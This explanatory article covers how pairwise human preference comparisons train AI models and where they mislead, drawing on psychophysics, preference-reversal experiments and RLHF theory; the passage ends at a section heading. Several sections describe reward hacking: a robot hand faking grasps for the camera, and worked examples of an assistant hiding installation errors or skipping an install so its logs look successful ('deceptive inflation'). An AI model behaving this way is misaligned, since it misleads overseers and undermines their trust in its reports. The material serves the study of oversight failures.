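# When Pairwise Preference Comparisons Mislead: Tasks Humans Cannot Judge Side by Side

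## How choices between two answers train an AI model

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two outputs and says which is better. Developers collect many of these judgements to train and rank AI models. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes a system that learned a task from people who watched two short video clips at a time and picked the better one. The paper also gives an early example of the method's limits. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its hand in front of them instead. From the camera's angle, this looked like a successful grasp and fooled the evaluators.

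To fix this, the team drew thick white lines into the scene to make depth easier to estimate, and didn't change the comparisons. The evaluators had been misled by what the camera showed them, and a person scoring each clip out of ten from the same angle would presumably have made the same mistake.

### From a choice to a trained model

The hand was a by-product of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human judgements. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward), and shifts towards whatever earned more. In a video game, the reward can be the game score. Most things people want from a machine have no ready-made score, and a formula for one is hard to write. OpenAI's team spent two hours on a reward formula for a simulated robot's backflip. They then trained the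 robot on about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour of an evaluator's time, and thought the resulting flip was much more elegant.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the procedure. The system starts by acting at random. Software cuts its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks one, calls it a tie, or says that the two can't be compared, in which case the pair is left out of the data. People typically took three to five seconds to answer. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of behaviour a score. The system trains on these scores for many hours, and people judge less than one per cent of what it does.

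The cycle then repeats with new clips, because early choices alone can train the agent badly. When the researchers fitted the reward model only to choices gathered at the start of training, the game-playing agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. With repeated feedback, 700 human choices per task brought the method close to the results of training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks.

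For language models, people compare written answers instead of clips. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors served as annotators, the people who judge model outputs for training or evaluation. For each prompt, an annotator ranked four to nine answers. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave thirty-six. They trained a reward model on these comparisons to assign a single number to an answer, given its prompt, and then adjusted the language model so that its answers received higher numbers.

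This last step also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its earlier version. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without such a penalty, language models often produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained with the penalty, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

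The method has since spread and changed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes developers continually updating the preference data and the reward models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials used in later training stages. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) presents this approach alongside the classical pipeline.

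Other training recipes, such as the openly described *Rufus-Air* (2026), use an existing reward model and collect no new human labels. In both variants, a wrong choice in the comparison pairs still pushes the model the wrong way, and with an existing reward model, there is no new human judgement to correct it.

### The formula behind the reward model

A choice is a single fact, "this one", while a reward is a number. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two hidden quality scores into the probability that a person chooses one option over the other. (Thurstone's model of comparison, from psychology, is an older relative.) If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

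P(A chosen over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where e is the constant 2.718. Suppose the scores are 2 and 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, gives 0.73. The formula predicts that people will choose the first answer 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give exactly the same figure, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%.

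Developers know which answers people chose but not the scores, so they adjust the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first answer and 1.31 if they pick the second, in which case training moves the two scores closer together.

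The reward model infers how much better one answer is from how often people choose it, so it cannot distinguish a large improvement from one that people often notice. If a trivial gain in polish leads 95% of annotators to choose the polished answer, the two scores end up about three points apart. If half the annotators notice a serious factual correction and the other half choose at random, the corrected answer wins 75% of the time and the gap is 1.1 points.

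The formula also makes assumptions about people, and Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* describes the standard theory, in which every answer to a given prompt has a fixed human-preference reward that the learner does not know. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved that if annotators choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, the ideal reward model reproduces their preferences, up to a constant. Those preferences may still be wrong about the answers. If annotators choose in some other way, the trained model can be badly tuned. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted the rule in 2017 by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes at a steady rate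 even when one clip is far better than the other.

### Why developers preferred comparisons to scores

Instead of comparing two answers, annotators could score each one, say from one to ten. Christiano and colleagues say they avoided scores mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. Two annotators who agree about which answer is better may still differ over whether it deserves a six or an eight, but a comparison doesn't require them to share a scale. Casper and colleagues add that scoring takes more mental effort, that human scores are often poorly calibrated, and that annotators differ more from one another when scoring. Comparisons are also cheap to collect, because a contractor who spends a few seconds on each choice can get through hundreds of pairs in an hour.

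Comparisons also suit the networks that learn from them, though the evidence for this is more mixed than the method's popularity suggests. Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models on comparisons and others on total scores, both supplied by a computer program that knew the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that a network had trouble predicting them. On the Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. Since no human gave scores in that test, it measured how well networks fit the two kinds of data. The claim about human consistency rests on the researchers' experience with their own tasks.

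Judging an answer is also easier than writing one. A person who could never write a good poem about a goldfish can often pick the better of two, an example Lambert uses in *Lecture 8* of the same course to explain where preferences are needed. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so the developer doesn't need anyone's opinion of it. Developers use comparisons for tasks that have no such check, including many on which people's judgement is least reliable.

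Some developers ask annotators how strongly they prefer one answer. For early versions of Claude, Anthropic used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". These ratings are a step from ordinal feedback, which records only which answer is better, towards cardinal feedback, which also records by how much. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the ratings to a winner and a loser before training. Meta used strength of preference to train Llama 2's reward model but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

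### What a useful comparison requires

A choice between two outputs can teach a model the right thing only if the difference that matters is visible in the outputs and the judge can detect it. The difference must also matter already when the judge chooses, since a choice made today cannot take account of what happens next month. In the robot hand example, the difference was not visible because a flat picture did not show the distance between the hand and the object.

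Comparisons can go wrong through three distinct faults, and the repairs differ, so it is worth keeping them apart.

A comparison can lose information that the judge has, because it records which answer she prefers but not by how much. If a friend says she prefers the train to the bus, you don't know whether she would pay two pounds extra for it or fifty. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values actions of type A at 1. She values actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% she overlooks their merit and values them at 0. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model ranks it higher. If the evaluator had given scores instead, B would have averaged 4 against A's 1 and ranked higher despite her oversights.

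The judge is at fault when the person cannot see or cannot recognise the difference, like someone with no Portuguese choosing between two Portuguese translations. Seeing only part of what the system did or caused goes by the name of partial observability, and Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, have treated it formally. The Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues contain a rough test for this fault. On the game Qbert, a program that compared clips by their true score eventually trained an agent nearly as well as the score itself did. With human judges, the agent never learned to beat the first level. The format was the same in both cases, which points to the people, and the researchers suspected that one- or two-second clips of Qbert were simply confusing to watch. (The human result comes from a single run, so the test is only suggestive.)

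Timing is the problem when people are asked to judge before anyone could judge well. A shopper who lies on a mattress for two minutes learns little about what a year of sleeping on it would be like. Ouyang and colleagues had this problem with a label for single answers rather than a comparison. They first asked annotators to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. They asked instead about things annotators could find in the text, such as sexual or violent content. These labels were easier to give but no longer measured the harm itself.

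As this case shows, problems with who judges and when they judge can distort a score out of ten as well as a choice between two answers. A study that collected ratings of single answers can therefore be good evidence of what annotators miss, but it doesn't show whether comparing two answers makes those problems worse.

The faults in pairwise comparison are especially harmful when an answer's results are delayed or its flaws are hidden. For example, a tenant who asks a chatbot for a letter to the landlord might pick the angrier of two drafts, but won't find out until weeks later whether the boiler gets mended. A summary of the lease might read smoothly but leave out the penalty for moving out early, and a tenant who wanted the summary to avoid reading the lease is unlikely to notice.

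Rare failures are hard to catch with pairwise comparisons, because a more skilled judge or a longer wait doesn't help if neither answer contains the failure. Imagine a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and gives a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers. An annotator who reads 500 of its answers has about a 95% chance of never seeing the error. If the annotator does see the dangerous answer and rejects it, the rejection counts as one lost comparison, the same as for a clumsy sentence.

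## What laboratory studies show about human comparison

The oldest work on pairwise comparison comes from psychophysics, the science of how physical quantities such as weight and brightness relate to what people perceive. A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person can reliably detect. According to Weber's law, it is a constant fraction of the starting amount, so someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 needs about 204 grams to notice a change from 200.

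The limit isn't sharp, though. A person who lifts the same two weights twenty times will not always call the same one heavier. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone used this inconsistency as the basis for a theory that covers handwriting and children's drawings as well as weights. A handwriting specimen seems a little better or worse each time a person looks at it, and over many viewings these impressions form a bell curve around a typical value. When comparing two specimens, the person picks whichever seems better at that moment, which will sometimes be the worse one.

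In Thurstone's simplest case, the impressions of every item are equally scattered, and how good one item seems has no effect on how good the other seems. The probability that a person picks A is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / (σ√2))

where μA and μB are the typical impressions of A and B, σ is the standard deviation of the scatter, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The √2 appears because the person compares two impressions and both of them vary. The Bradley-Terry model has the same form, with a slightly different curve in place of Φ.

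### How many judges a small difference needs

Suppose A is better than B by 0.2σ. Dividing 0.2 by √2 gives 0.141, and Φ(0.141) is 0.556, so a judge picks A about 56% of the time. By a common convention, a difference is just noticeable when people judge it correctly 75% of the time, which takes a gap of about 0.95σ, nearly five times the gap in this example.

A vote can make up for weak individual judgements. If n judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the share who vote for A averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the majority to be right 95% of the time, p has to lie 1.645 of these standard deviations above one half, which gives

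n ≈ 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)² ≈ 2.71 × 0.247 / 0.00316 ≈ 210

If A were better by one σ, each judge would be right 76% of the time and a panel of nine would be enough. OpenAI had about 40 annotators for InstructGPT, far too few for 210 judges to vote on any one pair. A reward model partly makes up for the shortage by learning from many different pairs that show the same kind of difference.

The calculation assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that B is written in a more confident tone, and every judge overrates it by 0.3σ because of this. B then seems better by 0.1σ, and each judge picks A only 47% of the time. A panel of 210 gets the right answer about one time in five, and a panel of 2,100 less than one time in a hundred. Adding votes averages out random errors but not an error that every judge shares. Scores out of ten would have the same problem,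 because the error comes from the judges rather than the comparison format.

In applying his law, Thurstone thought it was probably safe to assume that a group's impressions of a weight form a bell curve, but less certain for handwriting or English composition, where prejudices for or against particular features might split the group. He still applied the simplest case of the law to a matter of values in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, where each person judged each pair once.

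He also showed that two pairs can have the same win rate but different gaps between their items. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, specimen B beats A in 71% of judgements and C beats B in 71%. But the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B, because people's impressions of the better specimens vary more. A formula that assumes equal variation, as the Bradley-Terry model does, would make the two gaps the same size. This error comes from converting choices into scores, and it would occur even if every judge were unbiased.

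### Judging options together or one at a time

Thurstone knew that his simplest case ignored how an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse, which exaggerates the difference between them. Later experimenters tested directly whether people value things differently when they see two at once.

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more. The difference between those separate groups was weak evidence on its own, since chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten, but the reversal between joint and separate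 viewing was highly significant.

Every student in the experiment named a price, including those who saw both dictionaries, so the reversal came from seeing the two options together rather than from having to choose between them. Hsee's explanation is that a torn cover looks bad even with nothing to compare it with, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see a second one.

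*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the same pattern in a hiring experiment. Students proposed salaries for two imaginary programmers, one who had written 70 programs in the required language and one who had written ten but had much better grades. On average, students who saw both offered $33,200 to the more experienced candidate and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Those who saw only one offered $26,800 to the more experienced candidate or $32,700 to the one with better grades.

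If the trouble with judging one option alone is the lack of a yardstick, then supplying one should cure it. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003%) but held only five discs, and the other had more distortion (0.01%) but held twenty. Half the students also learned that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee and colleagues report these average prices:

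| What students saw | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Both players, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One player, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, with range | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew the range, the judgements of those who saw only one player put the two players in the same order as the judgements of those who saw both. The separate judgements had gone wrong because the students lacked background information, and one sentence of it corrected the problem as well as a side-by-side comparison did.

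Comparison has its clearest advantage when one option is plainly better. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one dinner set at a time judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The larger set was better because its owner could throw away the broken pieces and still have more crockery. When people saw the sets together, they preferred the larger one.

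In other cases it is hard to say which judgement is mistaken. Hsee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people compared the two, 75% found the $600 settlement more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. The $600 settlement pays them $100 more, but it also leaves them resenting a neighbour who got $800. The design resembles the choice AI developers face between comparing answers and scoring them, although it changes both how people respond and whether they see the options together.

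### Differences that matter only side by side

Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argued that people who see options together overestimate how much some of the differences will matter to someone who has only one. They expected this error for differences of degree, such as one flat having a slightly larger kitchen than another, but not for differences between good and bad, such as an interesting job and a tedious one.

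In one study, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems and rated how happy they would be on a nine-point scale. Students who considered several sales figures together predicted a happiness of 3.34 for 80 copies and 8.54 for 240. Those who considered only one figure gave much closer ratings, 7.14 for 80 and 7.86 for 240. But the difference between selling no copies and selling 80 was larger among students who considered only one figure, at 5.0 points compared with 1.7 for those who considered several. Seeing the figure of 240 made selling 80 copies seem only a little better than selling none.

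In an experiment with real choices and experiences, some students at a university in eastern China chose between recalling a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and recalling a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of these students, 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students were given one of the combinations and were not told about the other. On a scale from −4 to +4, those who recalled a success averaged 2.41 and those who recalled a failure averaged −0.71. The size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how much these students enjoyed it.

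The choosers had full information about both options, but they decided before having the experience. The comparison may therefore have misled them, or they may have judged too early. Hsee and Zhang had separated these explanations in an experiment with lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Students who compared the lists expected reading 25 unpleasant words to feel worse than reading ten, but students who read one list felt about the same whether it had ten unpleasant words or 25. Another group predicted how they would feel about a single list without reading it. Their predictions resembled the readers' experience, which points to the side-by-side comparison, rather than early judgement, as the source of the error.

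This evidence has only partly replicated. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated Hsee and Zhang's poem and word experiments with 824 online participants. The poem result replicated, but in the word experiment, where participants copied and pasted the words, people who saw the options together did not consistently exaggerate the differences. The replication did not cover the chocolate experiment, the only one of the three in which people chose between two options. Hsee and Zhang also found a limit to the bias. When they replaced sales figures with a professor's grades from A to D, joint and separate judgements were almost the same, because students already know what a C means.

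### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Other research compares choices with prices. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with equal or nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose a bet from each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

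When students had chosen the safer bet, they set a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time, and 127 of the 173 students did so every time. They set a higher price on the safer bet only 6% of the time after choosing the riskier one. Students who contradicted themselves had rated their original preference just as strong as students who did not, so indifference doesn't explain the contradictions. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that a person setting a price starts from the amount to be won and doesn't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas a person choosing between bets has no such starting point.

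In a smaller version, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for money, after careful instructions and several chances to revise their answers. The corresponding figures were 56% and 11%. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safer bet all three times, but each time he priced it at 400 points, the most it could pay, and priced the riskier bet higher, at between 500 and 650.

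The finding has replicated well. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, casino patrons in Las Vegas showed the same pattern. In 1979, the economists Grether and Plott expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to remove the effect, but it persisted, as Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) recount in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*. *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (2022) reports similar reversals for future payments, though their cause is disputed.

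Anyone choosing a feedback format needs to know whether preference reversals come from how people choose or how they price. Loomes and Pogrebna inferred what each bet was worth to a person from repeated choices between the bet and sums of money, and most of the reversals disappeared. When the same people stated a value directly, the reversals returned strongly and people overvalued all the bets. The original experiments also varied how people saw the bets, since people chose between them in pairs but priced them one at a time. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* separated the effect of viewing bets singly or together from the effect of choosing or pricing. In both choosing and pricing, people preferred the riskier bets when they saw them one at a time and the safer bets when they saw them together.

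This evidence favours pairwise comparison over stated prices, at least for consistency. It cannot show that the choices were correct, because the paired bets were worth about the same on average. It is less relevant to scores out of ten. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether annotations reflect real preferences, cites Lichtenstein and Slovic as evidence that people choose one option but rate another higher on a numerical scale. But that scale was money, and in Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier work, ratings of attractiveness depended mainly on the odds, as choices did.

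### Preferences that run in a circle

A reward model gives each answer a single score. If answer A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, so the scores cannot match the choices of a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Psychologists call such preferences intransitive.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce intransitive preferences. He used five gambles, ranging in small steps from 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00 to 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. The odds barely differed between neighbouring gambles, so a person could ignore them and take the larger prize. The difference in odds was obvious between the first and last gambles, and the same person might switch to the better odds. Tversky tested eight students whom he had selected for showing signs of this pattern in a trial session, and concluded that people can be intransitive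 in consistent and predictable ways.

Later researchers were less sure of Tversky's finding. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that Tversky's statistics did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reexamined Tversky's data and other results and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was still lacking. Loomes and Pogrebna found that, after allowing for random variation, most people's repeated choices between bets were transitive. Tversky designed the gambles and selected the students to bring out intransitivity, so his results are not an estimate of how common it is.

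Circles can also appear in pooled data when every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, and collecting more judgements from the same people would produce the same majorities again.

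### From weights and gambles to AI answers

Thurstone's arithmetic applies to any judgement with random error, including a choice between two essays. But judges' errors are less likely to be independent when they compare text. Two people lifting weights in separate rooms have little reason to make the same mistake, whereas annotators work from the same instructions, and many may like the same tone or length. The estimate of 210 judges is therefore optimistic for text.

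Comparison helped Hsee's students interpret what they saw, and they could see every attribute that mattered. Students who judged a dictionary alone didn't know what to make of its 20,000 entries, but the number was on the page. The benefit is more limited with chatbot answers, which don't come with a count of their factual errors. Comparison exposes a hidden flaw in one answer only when the other happens to contradict it. An annotator who sees two different dates for the same treaty may notice the conflict and look it up, but if both answers give the same wrong date, comparing them won't reveal the error.

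Long outputs are also hard to compare side by side. Someone comparing two 2,000-word reports reads one and then the other, and by the end remembers only parts of the first. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, because a person who judges one option after another still recalls the earlier one. Comparisons of long texts probably fall between the two. A record of an AI agent's work, such as an afternoon of edits to a company's files, may be too long for the annotator to read, in which case the annotator compares two summaries instead.

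Distinction bias plausibly affects AI training too, because annotators see two answers while users usually see one. An annotator can easily prefer an answer that lists eight ways to save on heating to one that lists five, though a user who received the five would hardly miss the other three. None of these experiments tested AI answers. Thurstone also suspected that contrast is weaker between items with many other noticeable attributes, such as handwriting specimens, than between weights or shades of grey. If he was right, comparison should exaggerate differences between essays less than differences between sales figures.

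Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many training comparisons involve clear differences in quality, which people probably judge from stable preferences. They worry more about judging whether an answer is, for example, politically neutral or emotionally supportive, because an annotator may have no settled view and may form one on the spot. Lambert warns that preferences can become intransitive when the options are complex. The gambling experiments can't confirm or refute this, since a bet with two outcomes and printed odds is far simpler than a page of advice.

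The laboratory studies provide the least evidence about results that arrive late. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students played their bets in the same session, and Hsee and Zhang's students finished their chocolate within minutes.

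## What comparisons cannot reveal even in unlimited numbers

Thurstone showed arithmetically that extra judges can make up for random error. Theorists have since asked what a developer would still not know after collecting unlimited comparisons, which in the best case is almost nothing.

Suppose a judge sees everything the system did and chooses exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If she picks A over B 73% of the time, a developer can calculate the gap in value between them. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so A is worth one point more than B. Each win rate corresponds to exactly one gap, so a developer with enough comparisons can find the gap between any two courses of action. Lang and colleagues restate the general result, proved by Skalse and others in 2023, that the choice probabilities determine the total value of every possible course of action up to an additive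 constant. Comparisons can't reveal the constant, but adding ten points to everything doesn't change which course of action is best.

The proof assumes that the judge sees everything, that we know how the strength of her preference for an option relates to how often she picks it, and that a single set of values underlies all the choices. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice, and collecting more comparisons of the same sort does not fix the resulting errors.

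### Judging from a log file

In the model of Lang and colleagues, the judge sees only observations, such as a log file. She forms a belief about what happened, with a probability for each possible history, and values the observation at the average of those histories, weighted by her belief. She then compares these averages by the Bradley-Terry formula. Standard RLHF treats her estimate as the value of what the system really did. A policy, written π, is the system's rule for choosing actions, and two quantities describe how good it is:

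J(π) = the average true value of what the system does

J_obs(π) = the average value that the judge estimates from what she sees of it

Developers want a high J. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs, which is the one that looks best.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves a clean log. Some invented numbers show the effect on a single comparison. Say that a successful installation is worth 5 points, a failure with a visible error −1, and a failure with a hidden error −2, because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong. A judge who gives a clean log an 80% chance of meaning success values it at

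0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 3.6

That is 4.6 points more than the visible error, so she picks the clean log 99% of the time. Had she known that both installations failed, she would have picked it only 27% of the time. Further comparisons would only measure the 99% more precisely.

A more suspicious judge may not help much. In the paper's version, the assistant has installed some drivers, worth 1 point, and may go on to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for general computing on graphics chips. A successful installation adds 10 points and leaves a confirmation in the log. A visible failure subtracts 5 points, and a hidden one subtracts 5 plus a penalty for hiding it, set here at 1. If the log contains no message about CUDA, the assistant either skipped the installation or hid a failure. A judge who suspects a hidden failure with probability q values this log at 1 − 6q, and she values a log with a visible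 failure at −4. Hiding a failure therefore gets the better rating whenever q is below five sixths. Even a judge who is 80% sure that the assistant hid a failure prefers the log without a CUDA message, because there is a 20% chance that nothing went wrong.

Over many installations, the numbers work out as follows if half of them succeed and the judge puts q at one half:

| Policy | True average value (J) | Value as judged (J_obs) |
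|---|---|---|
| Attempt the installation, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt the installation, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define the judge's overestimation error for a course of action as the amount by which her estimate exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which her estimate falls short, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging these errors over everything a policy does gives Ē⁺ and Ē⁻.

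A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it makes the judge overestimate more (a higher Ē⁺) and also looks better overall (a higher J_obs). The assistant that hides errors does this, with an average overestimate of 1.5 points in the table.

Overjustification means lowering both Ē⁻ and J. The system corrects the judge's undue pessimism, but the correction isn't worth the reduction in J. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends her whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

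Which of the two a system learns can depend on how trusting the judge is. In another example, an assistant's task is to install the Python package NumPy. A successful installation normally prints nothing, though the assistant can switch on a long report that the user would rather not read. The assistant learns to print the report if the judge is distrustful, but learns to skip the installation if the judge is very trusting, because that judge takes silence as a sign of success.

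The main theorem concerns cases where RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy is not among those that look best. The selected policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best one. The reason is short. By definition,

J_obs(π) = J(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

The selected policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J. The difference Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must therefore be larger for the selected policy, so its overestimation error Ē⁺ is higher, its underestimation error Ē⁻ is lower, or both.

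The theorem assumes unlimited data, a judge who calculates expected values correctly from her beliefs, and events that always produce the same observation. Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't reason this way, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. They define deception by its effect on the judge's errors and on the training objective, so the theorem doesn't require the system to intend anything. The theorem describes the form of a failure but doesn't estimate how often failures occur. The paper's experiments used simulated judges in tiny artificial environments.

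One exception is a judge who knows exactly how the system tends to behave and reasons perfectly. Her errors would average out and J_obs would equal J, but she would already know enough to assess the policy without looking at the log.

This theory concerns pairwise comparisons, but the problem is that judges cannot see everything relevant, so it would affect scores out of ten too. It also affects direct preference optimization. *RLHS* (2025) extends the argument to consequences that judges cannot foresee.

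### Modelling what the judge believed

One reply is to take the evaluators' beliefs into account. In OpenAI's robot hand experiment, evaluators rewarded a hand that was only in front of the object, believing it had grasped the object. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that a developer who knows about this belief can conclude that the evaluators value grasping, and reward grasping from then on.

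Even if we model the judge's beliefs perfectly, her choices can fail to determine how much she values each outcome. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. The judge's choices reveal only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks they are equally likely, valuing both at 11 leads to the same choices as valuing success at 22 with error messages off and 0 with them on. A system that learned the second pair of values would switch off error messages every time.

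Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable changes the ambiguity. A change in values belongs to it if some reward function could produce the change and it averages to zero under the judge's belief, whatever she observes. They proved that unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the judge determine all values up to a constant only if the ambiguity contains just the zero change. The NumPy example meets this condition, but the CUDA example does not.

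The researchers also tested the idea with a simulated judge in four settings. Ordinary training failed to find the best policy in any of them. Training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one success to luck because their theory had predicted ambiguity there. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the judge cause only small errors in the inferred values.

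Modeling the judge is harder, because nobody holds a probability for every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré instead assume that people think in features, such as whether a proof is correct, and form an impression of how strongly each feature is present. Under this assumption, the ambiguity disappears if the judge's impressions, across everything she observes, vary enough to span all the combinations of features that can occur.

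The developer doesn't need to know her exact features either. A larger set works if her features are weighted sums of those in the set and the match is consistent with her beliefs. They propose building such a set from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that earlier belief models need a person to specify the possible beliefs, an approach that doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks.

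### Narrow wins and heavy losses

Even when a judge has a full view of both answers, a comparison records only which one is better, not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two models that answer three prompts. On one prompt, model A avoids a critical medical error that model B makes, an advantage worth 100 points. On each of the other two, B's answer is better by 0.2 points. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better by 99.6 points in total.

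A better algorithm could not solve this problem. Suppose model A is better on one prompt and model B on another, and two developers agree about both. If one developer cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second, they want different models. But their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm must give them the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum's proof covers every method that learns only from winners and losers. It holds even when annotators agree and the judge makes no mistakes, so the fault lies in the comparison format itself.

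The missing margins matter because training improves the answers to some prompts at the expense of others. The researchers followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimization. The average fit to people's choices improved, but for 27% of the examples it was worse than at the start, although a worse fit to a recorded choice doesn't always mean a worse answer.

Whitfill and Slocum's proof is compatible with the favourable result at the start of this section because the two assume different levels of consistency in the judge. The earlier result uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the judge sometimes picks the worse option, but less often when the gap is large. Unlimited comparisons therefore reveal how much better one option is. In the proof, the judge always picks the better option, so her choices don't show the size of the gap. Which result applies to real annotators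 depends on whether their inconsistency reflects how much a difference matters.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that a response's win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer it to another response, often does not show how much better it is, since people may reject an obvious spelling mistake as reliably as dangerous medical advice. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, which is not enough to estimate a win rate.

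Another of their arguments is weaker. They asked annotators to put a value on many improvements and found that the values clustered more tightly around the middle than the Bradley-Terry curve implies. But the curve describes how choices vary for one pair of answers, and it doesn't predict how differences in value are spread across thousands of pairs.

### Strategies as candidates in an election

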